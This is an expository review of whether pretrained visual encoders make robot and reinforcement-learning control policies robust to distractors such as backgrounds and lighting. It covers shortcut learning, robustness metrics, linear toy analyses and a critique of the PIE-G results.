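# Pretrained visual encoders and the robustness of control policies to visual distractors

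## Background: distractors, pretrained encoders and how robustness is measured

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that maps a robot's or simulated agent's observations, usually camera images and joint readings, to an action. Most such policies contain an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), and a smaller network that turns the features into actions. Robot data are expensive to collect, so many researchers use a pretrained encoder, one that has already learned from photographs, captioned web images or video. Early work aimed mostly at learning from fewer demonstrations, but it also raised the hope that an encoder trained on millions of different scenes might help a policy keep working despite irrelevant changes in its surroundings. A distractor is anything visible that does not affect which action is right, such as the background, the lighting,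 the texture of the table or an extra object. It is still unclear whether pretrained encoders make policies less dependent on distractors or introduce misleading features.

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much distractors reduce a robot's success. Their mobile robot picks up whichever object an instruction names, such as a Pepsi can, from the top of a cabinet. Its policy was trained on over 115,000 human demonstrations, using an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials in the familiar setting, but in only 52.8% after the researchers covered the cabinet top with patterned paper, although the objects and the movements needed to pick them up were the same. Success fell even though training had included randomly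 cropped and recoloured images, a common defence against such changes. Patterned paper on the wall behind the cabinet barely reduced success (88.9%). Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because the demonstrations contained many backgrounds but only three tables. Each new pattern was tested in just twelve trials, so the percentages are imprecise, but a fall of nearly forty points is unlikely to be due to chance.

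### Two ways of learning to act

That robot learned by behaviour cloning: an expert, human or scripted, demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the policy to copy the expert's action at every step. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, write the objective for a policy on top of a fixed pretrained encoder in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| a_t - \pi(\mathrm{enc}(o_t),\, p_t) \big\|^2$$

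Here $o_t$ is the camera image at time $t$, $p_t$ is the robot's joint readings, $a_t$ is the expert's action and $\mathrm{enc}$ is the encoder. Only $\pi$ changes during training.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without an expert, by trying actions and adjusting its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. Model-free methods learn from the reward directly, while model-based methods also learn a model that predicts what happens next, and use it to plan or practise. Much of the evidence on pretrained encoders comes from behaviour cloning and may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A cloned policy learns only from situations its expert visited, whereas a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, mistakes included, and those data change as it improves.

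### Relying on the wrong part of the image

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "observational overfitting" for cases where a reward-trained agent comes to depend on parts of the image that correlate with reward in training but have no bearing on how the underlying task works. Their example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward grows as the character moves to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an agent's choices, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. As the character moves forwards, the timer runs on and the clouds slide backwards, so both correlate with progress.

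An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward. With the scoreboard blacked out during training, reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, and the spread between runs was about 40. The scoreboard is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't cause it. A rule based on a spurious feature is called a shortcut, and it fails when the correlation no longer holds.

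Song and colleagues also formalize the problem by writing the observation in level $\theta$ as $\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$. Here $s$ is the true state of the game, $f$ produces the part of the image whose meaning is the same in every level, $g_\theta$ produces the part that differs between levels, and $h$ combines the two. In the simplest case everything is linear, and the observation stacks $W_c s$ on top of $W_\theta s$. If the best action is $P s$ for a matrix $P$, a policy can recover it from the upper part, the lower part, or any mixture that gives them weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ works on a new level, but on a single training level all of them act identically and earn the same reward, so more training on the same scenes does not solve the problem. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent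 cannot remove the component that depends on $W_\theta$. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

Policies on real robots also learn shortcuts. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a learned policy failed when a red block that had been in the background during training was removed. Cropping the images to the work area made the policy work again. The developers suspect that the visual encoder relied on incidental parts of the scene, but they did not test how much of the failure came from the encoder and how much from the network that follows it.

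A distractor can also harm a policy that has learned no shortcut. An object absent from the training images cannot have correlated with anything in them, but it still changes the features, so the policy receives inputs unlike any it learned from. Tsagkas and colleagues argue that pretrained encoders are especially vulnerable to this. These encoders are chosen because they represent a broad range of visual content, which includes much that the task does not need. On this account, a more recognisable new object is likely to move the features further from those seen in training.

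### From image to action

How much of a distractor reaches the policy depends on the steps between camera and action:

camera image → encoder → pooling → policy head (with joint readings) → action

Encoders are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, most often ResNet-50, slides small filters over the image in successive layers and outputs a coarse grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. Averaging these gives one vector for the whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector. Attention layers then replace each vector with a weighted mixture of all of them. There is usually one extra vector, the CLS token, which belongs to no square and comes to summarise the image. The single vector for the whole image, whether an average or a CLS token, is called the global feature, and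 the vectors for separate regions are called patch features.

Pooling condenses patch features into the policy's input. In the simplest arrangement, the policy receives only the global feature, which mixes information about the wall and tabletop with information about the object to be grasped, and the policy head has to separate the two. Spatial softmax instead computes the average position at which each feature channel is active and passes these coordinates to the policy. Pooling can also be learned, with weights that favour some regions over others.

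The policy head is usually small. Burns, Witzel and colleagues train a two-layer network on ten demonstrations per task in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023), and Tsagkas and colleagues train a four-layer network on 25.

A frozen encoder keeps its weights while the head learns. Full fine-tuning trains every layer of the encoder on the control task, and partial fine-tuning trains only some of them. Learning from scratch starts the encoder from random weights and trains it together with the policy. Freezing saves computation and preserves what the encoder learned beforehand, but the policy cannot recover details that the encoder discards, which can greatly reduce its success rate. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a policy with a fine-tuned encoder succeeded 97.0% of the time on *LIBERO*, a set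 of simulated manipulation tasks, and the same policy with the encoder frozen succeeded 77.2% of the time. A vision transformer trained from scratch did about as well as the frozen one (78.1%). These results measure skill at the task and do not show how the three would perform on a new table.

According to *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026), fine-tuning the encoder is more typical in robot learning than freezing it, but many robustness studies freeze it. Burns and colleagues do so to study the pretrained features themselves, so their main results describe a set-up that many working robots do not use.

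### Families of pretrained encoder

Pretrained encoders differ in their training images and in their training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. The oldest family learned to name the object in a photograph using ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled pictures. Researchers call this supervised training because people supplied the labels.

Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels. MoCo makes two altered copies of a photograph, cropped, recoloured or blurred, and trains the network to give both copies similar features while keeping other photographs' features apart. DINO also uses altered copies, but trains one network to match the output of a second, which is a slowly updated version of the first. Masked autoencoding hides much of the picture and trains the network to fill in the missing pieces. DINOv2 combines matching with masked prediction and was trained on 142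 million images. Encoders trained with these objectives would probably respond differently to distractors. Matching recoloured copies rewards features that ignore colour and brightness, whereas reconstruction rewards features that keep everything in the picture, including background details such as wallpaper. This is a guess based on the training objectives, and only tests on control tasks can show whether the difference matters to a robot.

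Image-text encoders learn from captioned pictures. CLIP trained on about 400 million pairs, learning to pick the right caption for each picture from all the captions in a batch. SigLIP instead judges separately whether each possible pairing of picture and caption is a match. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* that this makes training steadier with large batches. They say these encoders capture what things are, while the DINO family captures finer geometric detail such as depth and outline.

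Another family of encoders learned from video of people using their hands, on the theory that such footage resembles robot work more closely than web photographs do. R3M, trained on 4.3 million frames of first-person video, gives similar features to frames close together in time and matches clips to verbal descriptions. VIP used the same footage, but trained its encoder so that the distance between a frame's features and a goal image's features would measure progress towards the goal. MVP and VC-1 apply masked autoencoding to mixtures of such video and photographs, totalling about 4.5 million and 5.6 million frames respectively.

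Encoders trained on robot data remain rare because robot recordings are scarce compared with the data available on the internet. Sharma and colleagues train their encoder, CAIP, on 32,041 hours of first-person human video and only 88 hours of robot recordings. In the human video, they treat the pose of the person's hands as a stand-in for a robot's actions. CAIP learns to match an image and instruction with the hand movement over roughly the next two seconds. Vision-language-action models instead start from a large model pretrained on images and text, which developers then train on robot data to output actions.

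Encoders with the same name can differ considerably. Burns and colleagues tested a CLIP encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs, while Tsagkas and colleagues tested one trained on two billion, and the two teams also used different sizes of DINOv2. Two studies may therefore disagree about "CLIP" because they tested different networks.

### What the tests change

In the standard test, researchers train a policy in one setting, change how the scene looks, and run the policy with no further training. Scenes that look like those in training are called in-distribution, and scenes that look different are called out-of-distribution. In simulation, researchers recolour the background or play a video behind the agent. They also change the brightness, colour and direction of the light, swap the textures of tables, walls and objects, or add objects to the scene. Burns and colleagues add one,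 three and then nine household objects.

There is no settled order of difficulty among these changes. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, altered one factor at a time for reward-trained agents that search simulated houses for a named object. New materials on walls, floors and ceilings cut average success from 0.94 to 0.66, while clutter had no effect and lighting lowered success only to 0.92. In *GreenWAM* (2026), new background textures lowered a manipulation policy's performance by 12%, while extra objects and lighting lowered it by less than 1%. But in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that handle many tasks, new table and background textures lowered the policies' performance by under 5%, so the failure on patterned paper does not generalize to all policies.

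The size of a change in pixels is also a poor guide to how much it will hurt a policy. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the goal object with another of the same type, the image's colour distribution shifted by about one step on a scale of 255, but the score of an agent with an encoder trained from scratch fell from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted the distribution about five times as far, and the same agent scored 0.95.

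Some changes in these benchmarks are not strictly distractors. Moving the camera was the hardest test for Xie and colleagues' robot (45.8%), and raising or lowering the table by three centimetres reduced the *GreenWAM* policy's performance by 8%. But a different table height requires a different arm movement, so a policy should not ignore it. The goal object's appearance is a borderline case, because the agent needs some of it to recognise the object.

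### Absolute performance and relative drop

Studies report robustness in two main ways. Absolute performance is simply the success rate, or the reward, in the changed scene. The relative drop is the share of in-distribution performance that the change destroys, $(P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}})/P_{\text{in}}$. Xie and colleagues use a third figure, the generalization gap, which is the plain difference $P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}}$. These can rank the same encoders in opposite orders, as three invented encoders show:

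| Invented encoder | Success on training table | Success on new table | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% |
| C | 10% | 9% | 1 | 10% |

A has the best absolute performance and C the worst. C is still the most robust of the three when measured by relative drop, even though a robot using it would fail nine times in ten on any table.

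The reversal happens with real encoders. Sharma and colleagues dimmed the lights over a two-armed robot whose policies used frozen encoders. With CAIP, success fell from 81.3% to 43.1%; with the encoder of Qwen3.5, a general-purpose vision-language model, it fell from 36.1% to 24.3%. CAIP stayed well ahead but lost 47% of its original performance, while the Qwen encoder lost 33%. Adding two objects, a red book and a toy tower, produced the same reversal, with relative drops of 35% for CAIP and 21% for Qwen. Sharma and colleagues call CAIP the most robust in absolute terms, arguing that the Qwen policy had less room to fall. Absolute success is the right comparison for choosing an encoder to deploy, but it is weaker evidence that CAIP's features change less with the lighting, because a policy can do better in dim light merely by having started with a higher success rate.

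The relative drop has the opposite weakness, which is worst when the policy rarely succeeds even without distractors. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that alters the scene for robot policies, near-zero losses cluster where the policy succeeded in fewer than 20% of the unaltered trials and so had little success to lose. Comparisons are fairest between encoders with similar success in the training scene. When their success there differs, a drop means little without the two success rates used to calculate it.

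## Theory: when a frozen encoder shields a policy and when it passes distractors on

Write the camera image as $o = g(s, c)$. Here $s$ is the task state, meaning everything that determines the right action, such as the position of the object to grasp, and $c$ is the distractor, such as the colour of the wall. Leaving joint readings aside, the policy's action is

$$a = \pi(\mathrm{enc}(g(s, c))).$$

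A policy is invariant to the distractor if changing $c$ while holding $s$ fixed never changes this action $a$. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the same property in causal terms in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*. Their ideal policy satisfies $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $u$ is the task state and $v$ is the distractor. They measure departures from it by the conditional mutual information $I(a; v \mid u)$, which is how much information the distractor gives about the action once the task state is known.

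This measure can miss a policy's dependence on the background. If every demonstration of a given grasp has the same wall behind it, $v$ cannot vary once $u$ is fixed, so the measure is zero for every policy, even one that depends heavily on the wall. Detecting that dependence requires images that pair familiar task states with different backgrounds.

There are two ways for a policy to be invariant. The encoder can give the same features for $g(s, c)$ and $g(s, c')$, in which case any head on top of it is invariant. Alternatively, the features can change with $c$, but only in directions to which the head gives no weight. For small changes, the chain rule shows both possibilities:

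$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial c} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{enc}}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial c}, \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(o).$$

Invariance to distractors is not enough, because the features must also preserve $s$. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image is perfectly invariant, but a robot using it could not find the object.

### What freezing fixes

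Freezing the encoder fixes the middle factor in that product, so the control loss can change only the head. The loss therefore cannot make the encoder more sensitive to the distractor, even when that would lower the loss, or less sensitive, even when it is clear from the training data that the distractor is irrelevant.

The theoretical case for freezing comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which analyses a linear encoder with a linear head. Updating all the parameters distorts the pretrained features and leads to a larger error out of distribution than training the head alone, but a smaller one in distribution. The proof assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the test data are far from the training data. For a robot, the first assumption is the uncertain one, because an encoder trained on web photographs may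 represent the tabletop more strongly than the object on it.

### A background that never changes

Two small invented examples show what can go wrong even when the encoder preserves the task state perfectly. Both use a linear head. When several sets of weights fit the demonstrations exactly, the head uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the smallest-norm fit. Song and colleagues note that gradient descent on a linear least-squares problem finds this solution if the weights start at zero.

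In the constant-background example, the correct action is $s + 1$, and the encoder outputs $s$ and a background feature $b$, which equals 1 in every demonstration. The head computes $w_s s + w_b b + w_0$, where $w_0$ is a learned bias. An exact fit to the demonstrations requires $w_s = 1$ and $w_b + w_0 = 1$, and the smallest-norm solution is $w_s = 1$ and $w_b = w_0 = 0.5$. If the background at test is $b = -1$, the policy outputs $s - 0.5 + 0.5 = s$, which is wrong by 1.

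This background is constant in the training data, so it cannot correlate with the action, yet the policy depends on it. The usual account of shortcuts does not cover this case. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes shortcuts to training data in which task-relevant and irrelevant factors are not independent, as happens when a large dataset combines separately collected parts. A robot trained at a single table may also depend on its constant background.

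If the encoder multiplies the background by $k$, the error becomes $2k^2/(1 + k^2)$, which is 0.2 for $k = 1/3$ and 1.8 for $k = 3$. The error disappears if the norm being minimized excludes the bias term, because the bias then absorbs the whole offset. Subtracting each feature's training average also removes the error, because the background feature is then zero throughout training and its weight stays at zero.

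### A background that moves with the task

In the matched-background example, the right action is $s$, and the distractor $c$ equals $s$ in every demonstration. The encoder outputs $k_s s$ and $k_c c$, so the two scales describe how strongly it represents each cue. An exact fit needs $w_1 k_s + w_2 k_c = 1$, and the smallest-norm weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{k_s}{k_s^2 + k_c^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{k_c}{k_s^2 + k_c^2}.$$

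If $c$ flips at test, so that $c = -s$, the prediction is

$$\hat a = s\,\frac{k_s^2 - k_c^2}{k_s^2 + k_c^2}.$$

With scales $k_s = 1$ and $k_c = 2$, the policy outputs $-0.6s$ and moves in the wrong direction. With the scales swapped, it outputs $+0.6s$, which has the right sign but is too small. Both policies fit the demonstrations perfectly, and both encoders contain all the information about $s$ that the head needs. The encoder's relative scaling of the two cues alone determines which one the policy mostly relies on. In Song and colleagues' mixture of an invariant part and a level-specific part, $\alpha$ is 0.2 with the first encoder and 0.8 with the second.

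Fine-tuning would not help here. If training could also adjust $k_s$ and $k_c$, starting from 1 and 2, with the head's weights initialized at zero and very small gradient steps, both scales would grow by about 2% and the policy would still divide its reliance between $s$ and $c$ 0.2 to 0.8. Freezing the encoder prevents the small increase in sensitivity to $c$, but it doesn't prevent the failure, because the encoder already emphasized $c$ before control training began.

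Several small copies of a background feature can produce the same result as one large copy. For example, four copies of $c$ at scale 1 have the same effect as one copy at scale 2, because the smallest-norm fit spreads weight evenly over the copies. Standardising every feature to the same range would cancel differences in scale but not in the number of copies.

Removing one distractor from the encoder's features can make the policy rely more on another. If two distractors both equal $s$ in training and all scales are 1, each of the three cues receives a third of the weight, and flipping one distractor leaves a prediction of $s/3$. If the encoder drops the other distractor, the remaining one's weight rises to a half, and flipping it gives a prediction of 0. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a similar effect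 in a network trained on celebrity photographs to predict whether the person wore lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the network less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

### Feature availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, which the matched-background example also separates by construction. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and it is the same for $s$ and $c$ in the example. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. Hermann and colleagues vary availability partly through amplification, a multiplier that corresponds to $k_s$ and $k_c$ and that they use to represent both larger values and repeated copies of the feature.

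Small networks trained on synthetic data with two hidden features preferred the more amplified feature when both were equally predictive. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one case, the amplified feature was right 85% of the time and the other 90%, but the first was amplified 64 times as much, and the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would.

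The same team tested networks on images in which the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. In photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at identifying the bird when the background was misleading. This matters for robots because tables and walls usually fill more of the image than the object the robot must grasp. These were classification tests, and they do not show how strongly any particular pretrained encoder represents a tabletop.

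Xing and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for a linear policy. At the start of training, the gradient on each factor is proportional to that factor's covariance with the action, so a factor that varies over a wider range receives a larger initial update. In their example the wider range comes from differences between parts of the training data, whereas in the matched-background example it comes from the encoder.

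### How variation in the demonstrations changes the result

The matched-background policy fails because $s$ and $c$ always vary together in the demonstrations. Suppose instead that $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often and that $c = -s$ in 5% of demonstrations. Ordinary least squares then has a single solution, which puts all the weight on $s$ whatever the scales. A ridge penalty, which adds a cost for large weights, makes the policy depend partly on $c$ again. The correct output is $s$, and the table shows what each policy outputs when $c$ flips, with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights added to the mean squared error.

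| Encoder scales | $c = s$ in every demonstration | $c = -s$ in 5%, with penalty | $c = -s$ in 5%, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_s = 1$, $k_c = 2$ | $-0.60s$ | $+0.39s$ | $+1.00s$ |
| $k_s = 2$, $k_c = 1$ | $+0.60s$ | $+0.84s$ | $+1.00s$ |

A few counterexamples bring both policies closer to the right answer, and without a penalty they remove the dependence on the background entirely. With the penalty, some dependence remains, and it is larger for the encoder that emphasises the background. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a general version in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance on the background by swapping in an unrelated foreground, such as a truck against the blue background of a boat picture, and checking whether the model's output still follows the original label. Linear regression without a penalty does not rely on the background on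 average, as long as the data determine the weights uniquely, but ridge regression generally does.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where a larger penalty means more reliance on the background. Choosing training settings by performance in the familiar scene can therefore favour a less robust policy. Leaving out the penalty does not fully solve the problem, because they show that a model with many random, fixed features behaves like linear regression with a penalty.

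### Encoder, head and data

The table's rows differ in the encoder, and its columns differ in the demonstrations and the rule for fitting the head. A robustness experiment has to separate the same influences, so to attribute a difference to the encoder, researchers need to change only the encoder and keep the head, its training settings and the demonstrations fixed. Even then, a comparison on demonstrations from a single scene shows only how the encoders behave when nothing in the data separates task from background. The differences between encoders could shrink or vanish with more varied demonstrations, as they do in the last column.

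It also helps to measure the encoder's sensitivity directly, by comparing how far its features move when the background changes with how far they move when the task state changes. This ratio corresponds to $k_c/k_s$. Success in the training scene can't replace this measurement, because every policy in the first column fits its demonstrations exactly.

Work on image classification suggests that the head should be tested separately from the encoder. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks learn both the relevant and the spurious features, but that the final layer can weight the spurious ones too heavily. Retraining only that layer on a small dataset without the correlation matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary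 training with a method designed to perform well on groups for which the correlation fails. Most of the method's advantage came from better weighting in the last layer, and the two approaches learned about equally good features.

A policy head on a frozen encoder resembles that retrained layer, except that its demonstrations may contain the full correlation. If they do, a fragile policy is weak evidence of a bad encoder. Learned pooling counts as part of the head here because the control loss trains it.

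There are limits to what a better head can recover. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the relevant features only if the noise they leave unexplained is much smaller than the noise in the spurious features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks keep spurious features in their representations even after learning the relevant ones well, so a head trained later can still use the spurious ones.

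Removing background information from the encoder does not always help either. Khani and Liang give an example with two relevant features and one training case, in which the second relevant feature is zero. A model without the spurious feature gives that second feature no weight, although its true weight is 2. A model with the spurious feature implicitly gives it a weight $\alpha$, determined by how the spurious feature depends on it, and has a smaller error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. This benefit requires the spurious feature to keep its relationship to the task at test time. A new wall colour has no such relationship, so the example is more relevant to partly informative cues, such as an object's usual location, than to pure distractors.

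### Where the linear examples may mislead

Hermann and colleagues prove that networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are biased towards available features and that linear networks are not. The linear result differs from the matched-background example largely because they define bias differently. They measure whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, ignoring its overall size. In their approximation, which assumes very little noise, a linear network can learn only one shape, so the measure is zero whatever the scales. The function in their theorem still weights features that are equally predictive by their squared scales, as in the example. Their trained linear models were also relatively unbiased, probably because the two features disagreed often enough for the data to determine the weights.

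Linear models can also favour a shortcut because it is common in the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks on clustered data in which most examples share a biased attribute. The networks learn the shortcut faster, and it keeps a larger influence after training converges if the examples within each cluster vary. When that variation is very small, cluster size stops mattering. This bias can arise without any difference in feature scale, so equalising an encoder's feature scales might not remove it.

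The effect of a deeper head is also unsettled. Song and colleagues found that adding linear layers to a linear control policy narrowed the gap between training and test performance, and that deeper networks could also generalise better on simulated control tasks. Hermann and colleagues found that extra depth made ReLU classifiers more dependent on the shortcut. The two studies used different tasks and training data, so neither result is enough to predict what a deeper head would do on a particular pretrained encoder.

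Even emphasis is more complicated in practice than in the examples, and a scale factor captures only one aspect of it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and that researchers disagree on what makes a feature simple.

Real encoders may also mix $s$ and $c$ in the same feature. If dimming the lights halves the feature that encodes the object's position, a linear head halves its action, even if it gives no weight to any separate lighting feature and has learned no shortcut. More careful weighting cannot fix this if the training data contains no dim scenes.

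Finally, both examples concern a single prediction, but a robot acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next image. A small error may therefore grow during a task, or later actions may correct it.

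## Reward-trained agents tested on new backgrounds

A reward-trained agent gathers its own training images, and in most simulated benchmarks every image shows the same scenery. The agent can't learn from these images alone to separate the task from its surroundings, so what it relies on depends largely on its encoder's features. In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested whether an encoder trained on photographs provides better features than one trained alongside the policy. Their method, PIE-G, far outperformed its rivals on several of the hardest tasks, but the encoder was not the only difference between them.

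### PIE-G and moving backgrounds

PIE-G freezes the weights of a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. It takes the feature map from the second of the network's four groups of layers, flattens it and passes it through one trainable layer to the policy. The input is the last three camera frames, each 84 pixels wide.

The learning algorithm is DrQ-v2, a model-free method that normally trains a small convolutional encoder from scratch. It learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward of an action in a given situation, and a policy that picks actions with high estimated value. DrQ-v2 also shifts each training image by a few pixels at random, a mild form of data augmentation. Yuan and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 interaction steps, then ran it for 100 episodes in altered scenes with no further training.

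Most of the altered scenes come from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker or a running cheetah, and score from 0 to 1,000 per episode. One test recolours the scene at random. Two others play videos behind the agent, and the harder one uses busier, fast-switching videos and removes the floor.

The strongest rival on the hard videos was SVEA, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) introduced in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*. It trains an encoder from scratch on heavily altered images, which normally makes value learning unstable. A value function learns by moving its estimate towards a target $y$, the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next image. Altering that next image at random makes the target noisy, and training only on altered images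 can make the task too hard to learn even in the familiar scene. SVEA therefore computes the target from the plain image and fits both a plain and an altered copy of the current image to it, in essentially this form:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(o_t, a_t) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(o_t^{\mathrm{aug}}, a_t) - y\big)^2$$

Here $Q$ is the value function and $o_t^{\mathrm{aug}}$ is the altered image. Because both copies share a target, training pushes the agent to assign the same value to a situation when its surroundings change. The altered copies work like the counterexamples that reduced the linear policies' dependence on the background.

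Scores on the hard videos, with the spread between runs for the two leading methods, were as follows:

| Task | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | PIE-G | Gain over SVEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 130 | 393 ± 45 | 401 ± 21 | 2% |
| Walker Stand | 151 | 834 ± 46 | 852 ± 56 | 2% |
| Walker Walk | 34 | 377 ± 93 | 600 ± 28 | 59% |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 97 | 403 ± 174 | 786 ± 47 | 95% |
| Cheetah Run | 23 | 105 ± 37 | 154 ± 17 | 47% |
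| Finger Spin | 21 | 335 ± 58 | 762 ± 59 | 127% |

Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 55%, the mean of the six percentages in the last column. Two of those gains are about 2%, well within the spread between runs, while the gain on Finger Spin is 127%. Averaging the scores first gives 593 for PIE-G and 408 for SVEA, a gain of 45%. This gain is still large but specific to this test. On the easier videos, SVEA averaged 748 over the same six tasks and PIE-G 744, with SVEA well ahead on Cartpole (782 against 587). On the recoloured scenes, PIE-G averaged 785 over five tasks and SVEA 755.

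Yuan and colleagues also compared features directly by giving each encoder two images of the walker in the same pose against different backgrounds and subtracting one normalized feature map from the other. The average difference was 50.9% smaller for PIE-G's encoder than for SVEA's. The feature difference roughly corresponds to $k_c$, the encoder's sensitivity to the distractor in the matched-background example. The paper does not report how far the features move when the pose changes, so the more informative ratio $k_c/k_s$ is unknown.

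In their test with a simulated robot arm that closes a drawer on unfamiliar surfaces, the better method again depends on the measure. PIE-G succeeded in 99% of trials in training and averaged 75% over three new textures, a relative drop of 24%. SVEA succeeded in 70% of trials in training and averaged 63% on the new textures, a relative drop of 10%.

### Layers, pretraining data and fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues varied the layer from which the policy takes its features. In the recolouring test on Walker Walk, the first three groups of layers gave scores of 840, 884 and 845, and the fourth gave 306. Their explanation is that early layers keep the edges and outlines a controller needs, whereas the last layers keep only abstract information about what is in the picture. Agents using later layers also learned more slowly in the unaltered scene, so some of the drop at the fourth group is probably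 due to poorer skill at the task rather than lower robustness.

The pretraining data mattered too. On Walker Walk with hard videos, agents scored 600 with an encoder trained on ImageNet, 615 with one trained on CLIP's captioned images, and 441 with one trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. They scored 585 with an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels, using MoCo, so labels made little difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Ego4D did worse because its camera viewpoint differs from that of the control tasks.

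They nevertheless describe the Ego4D encoder as comparable to the earlier state of the art, but the comparison appears to contain a copying error. SVEA scores 441 ± 15 on Walker Stand in their table of pretraining datasets and 834 ± 46 in their main results. The lower figure is identical to the Ego4D encoder's score on Walker Walk in the same table. If 834 is correct, the Ego4D encoder beats SVEA on two of the four tasks (Walker Walk and Finger Spin) instead of three. It is about level on Cheetah Run (101 against 105) and loses clearly on Walker Stand (647 against 834). It averages 426 over the four tasks and SVEA averages 413, so there is little sign that pretraining on first-person video made agents more robust than training a small network on altered images. The ImageNet encoder still beats SVEA on all four tasks.

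Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder on the control task made the agents less robust. With hard video backgrounds, the Walker Walk score fell from 600 with frozen weights to 455 with fine-tuned ones, and the Walker Stand score fell from 852 to 771. This agrees with the theoretical result that full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features. But fine-tuning also sharply slowed learning in the training scene, so the fine-tuned agents may have been less skilled even before the background changed.

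### How much of the gain comes from the encoder

PIE-G did not rely on its pretrained encoder alone. In the DMControl tests, it also trained on images blended with unrelated pictures, an augmentation called random overlay:

$$o' = \alpha\, o + (1 - \alpha)\, I$$

Here $I$ is a picture from outside the task and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it shows through. PIE-G then added SVEA's second loss term for the blended images. The encoder's weights are frozen, but the layers above it can learn to ignore the changes that blending causes in the features. A blended image also resembles a scene with a video playing behind the agent, so training partly prepared the agent for the test.

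The SVEA baseline also differs from PIE-G in its learning algorithm. Hansen and colleagues' SVEA paper builds on SAC, an older method than DrQ-v2. Several SVEA scores in PIE-G's recolouring results, such as 760 ± 145 on Walker Walk, exactly match those in the SVEA paper, so the baseline appears to be the published SAC version rather than a new run on DrQ-v2.

PIE-G's encoder is also not entirely frozen. A ResNet contains batch normalization layers, which subtract the mean of each feature channel and divide by its standard deviation. A frozen network would usually keep the values it stored during pretraining, but PIE-G updates them while the policy trains and recalculates them from the images it receives at test time. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved scores in the hardest scenes. It lets the encoder adapt to a new scene without changing its weights. For example, if a new background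 raises a feature by the same amount in every frame, subtracting the new mean removes the change before it reaches the policy. The small network in DrQ-v2 has no batch normalization layers.

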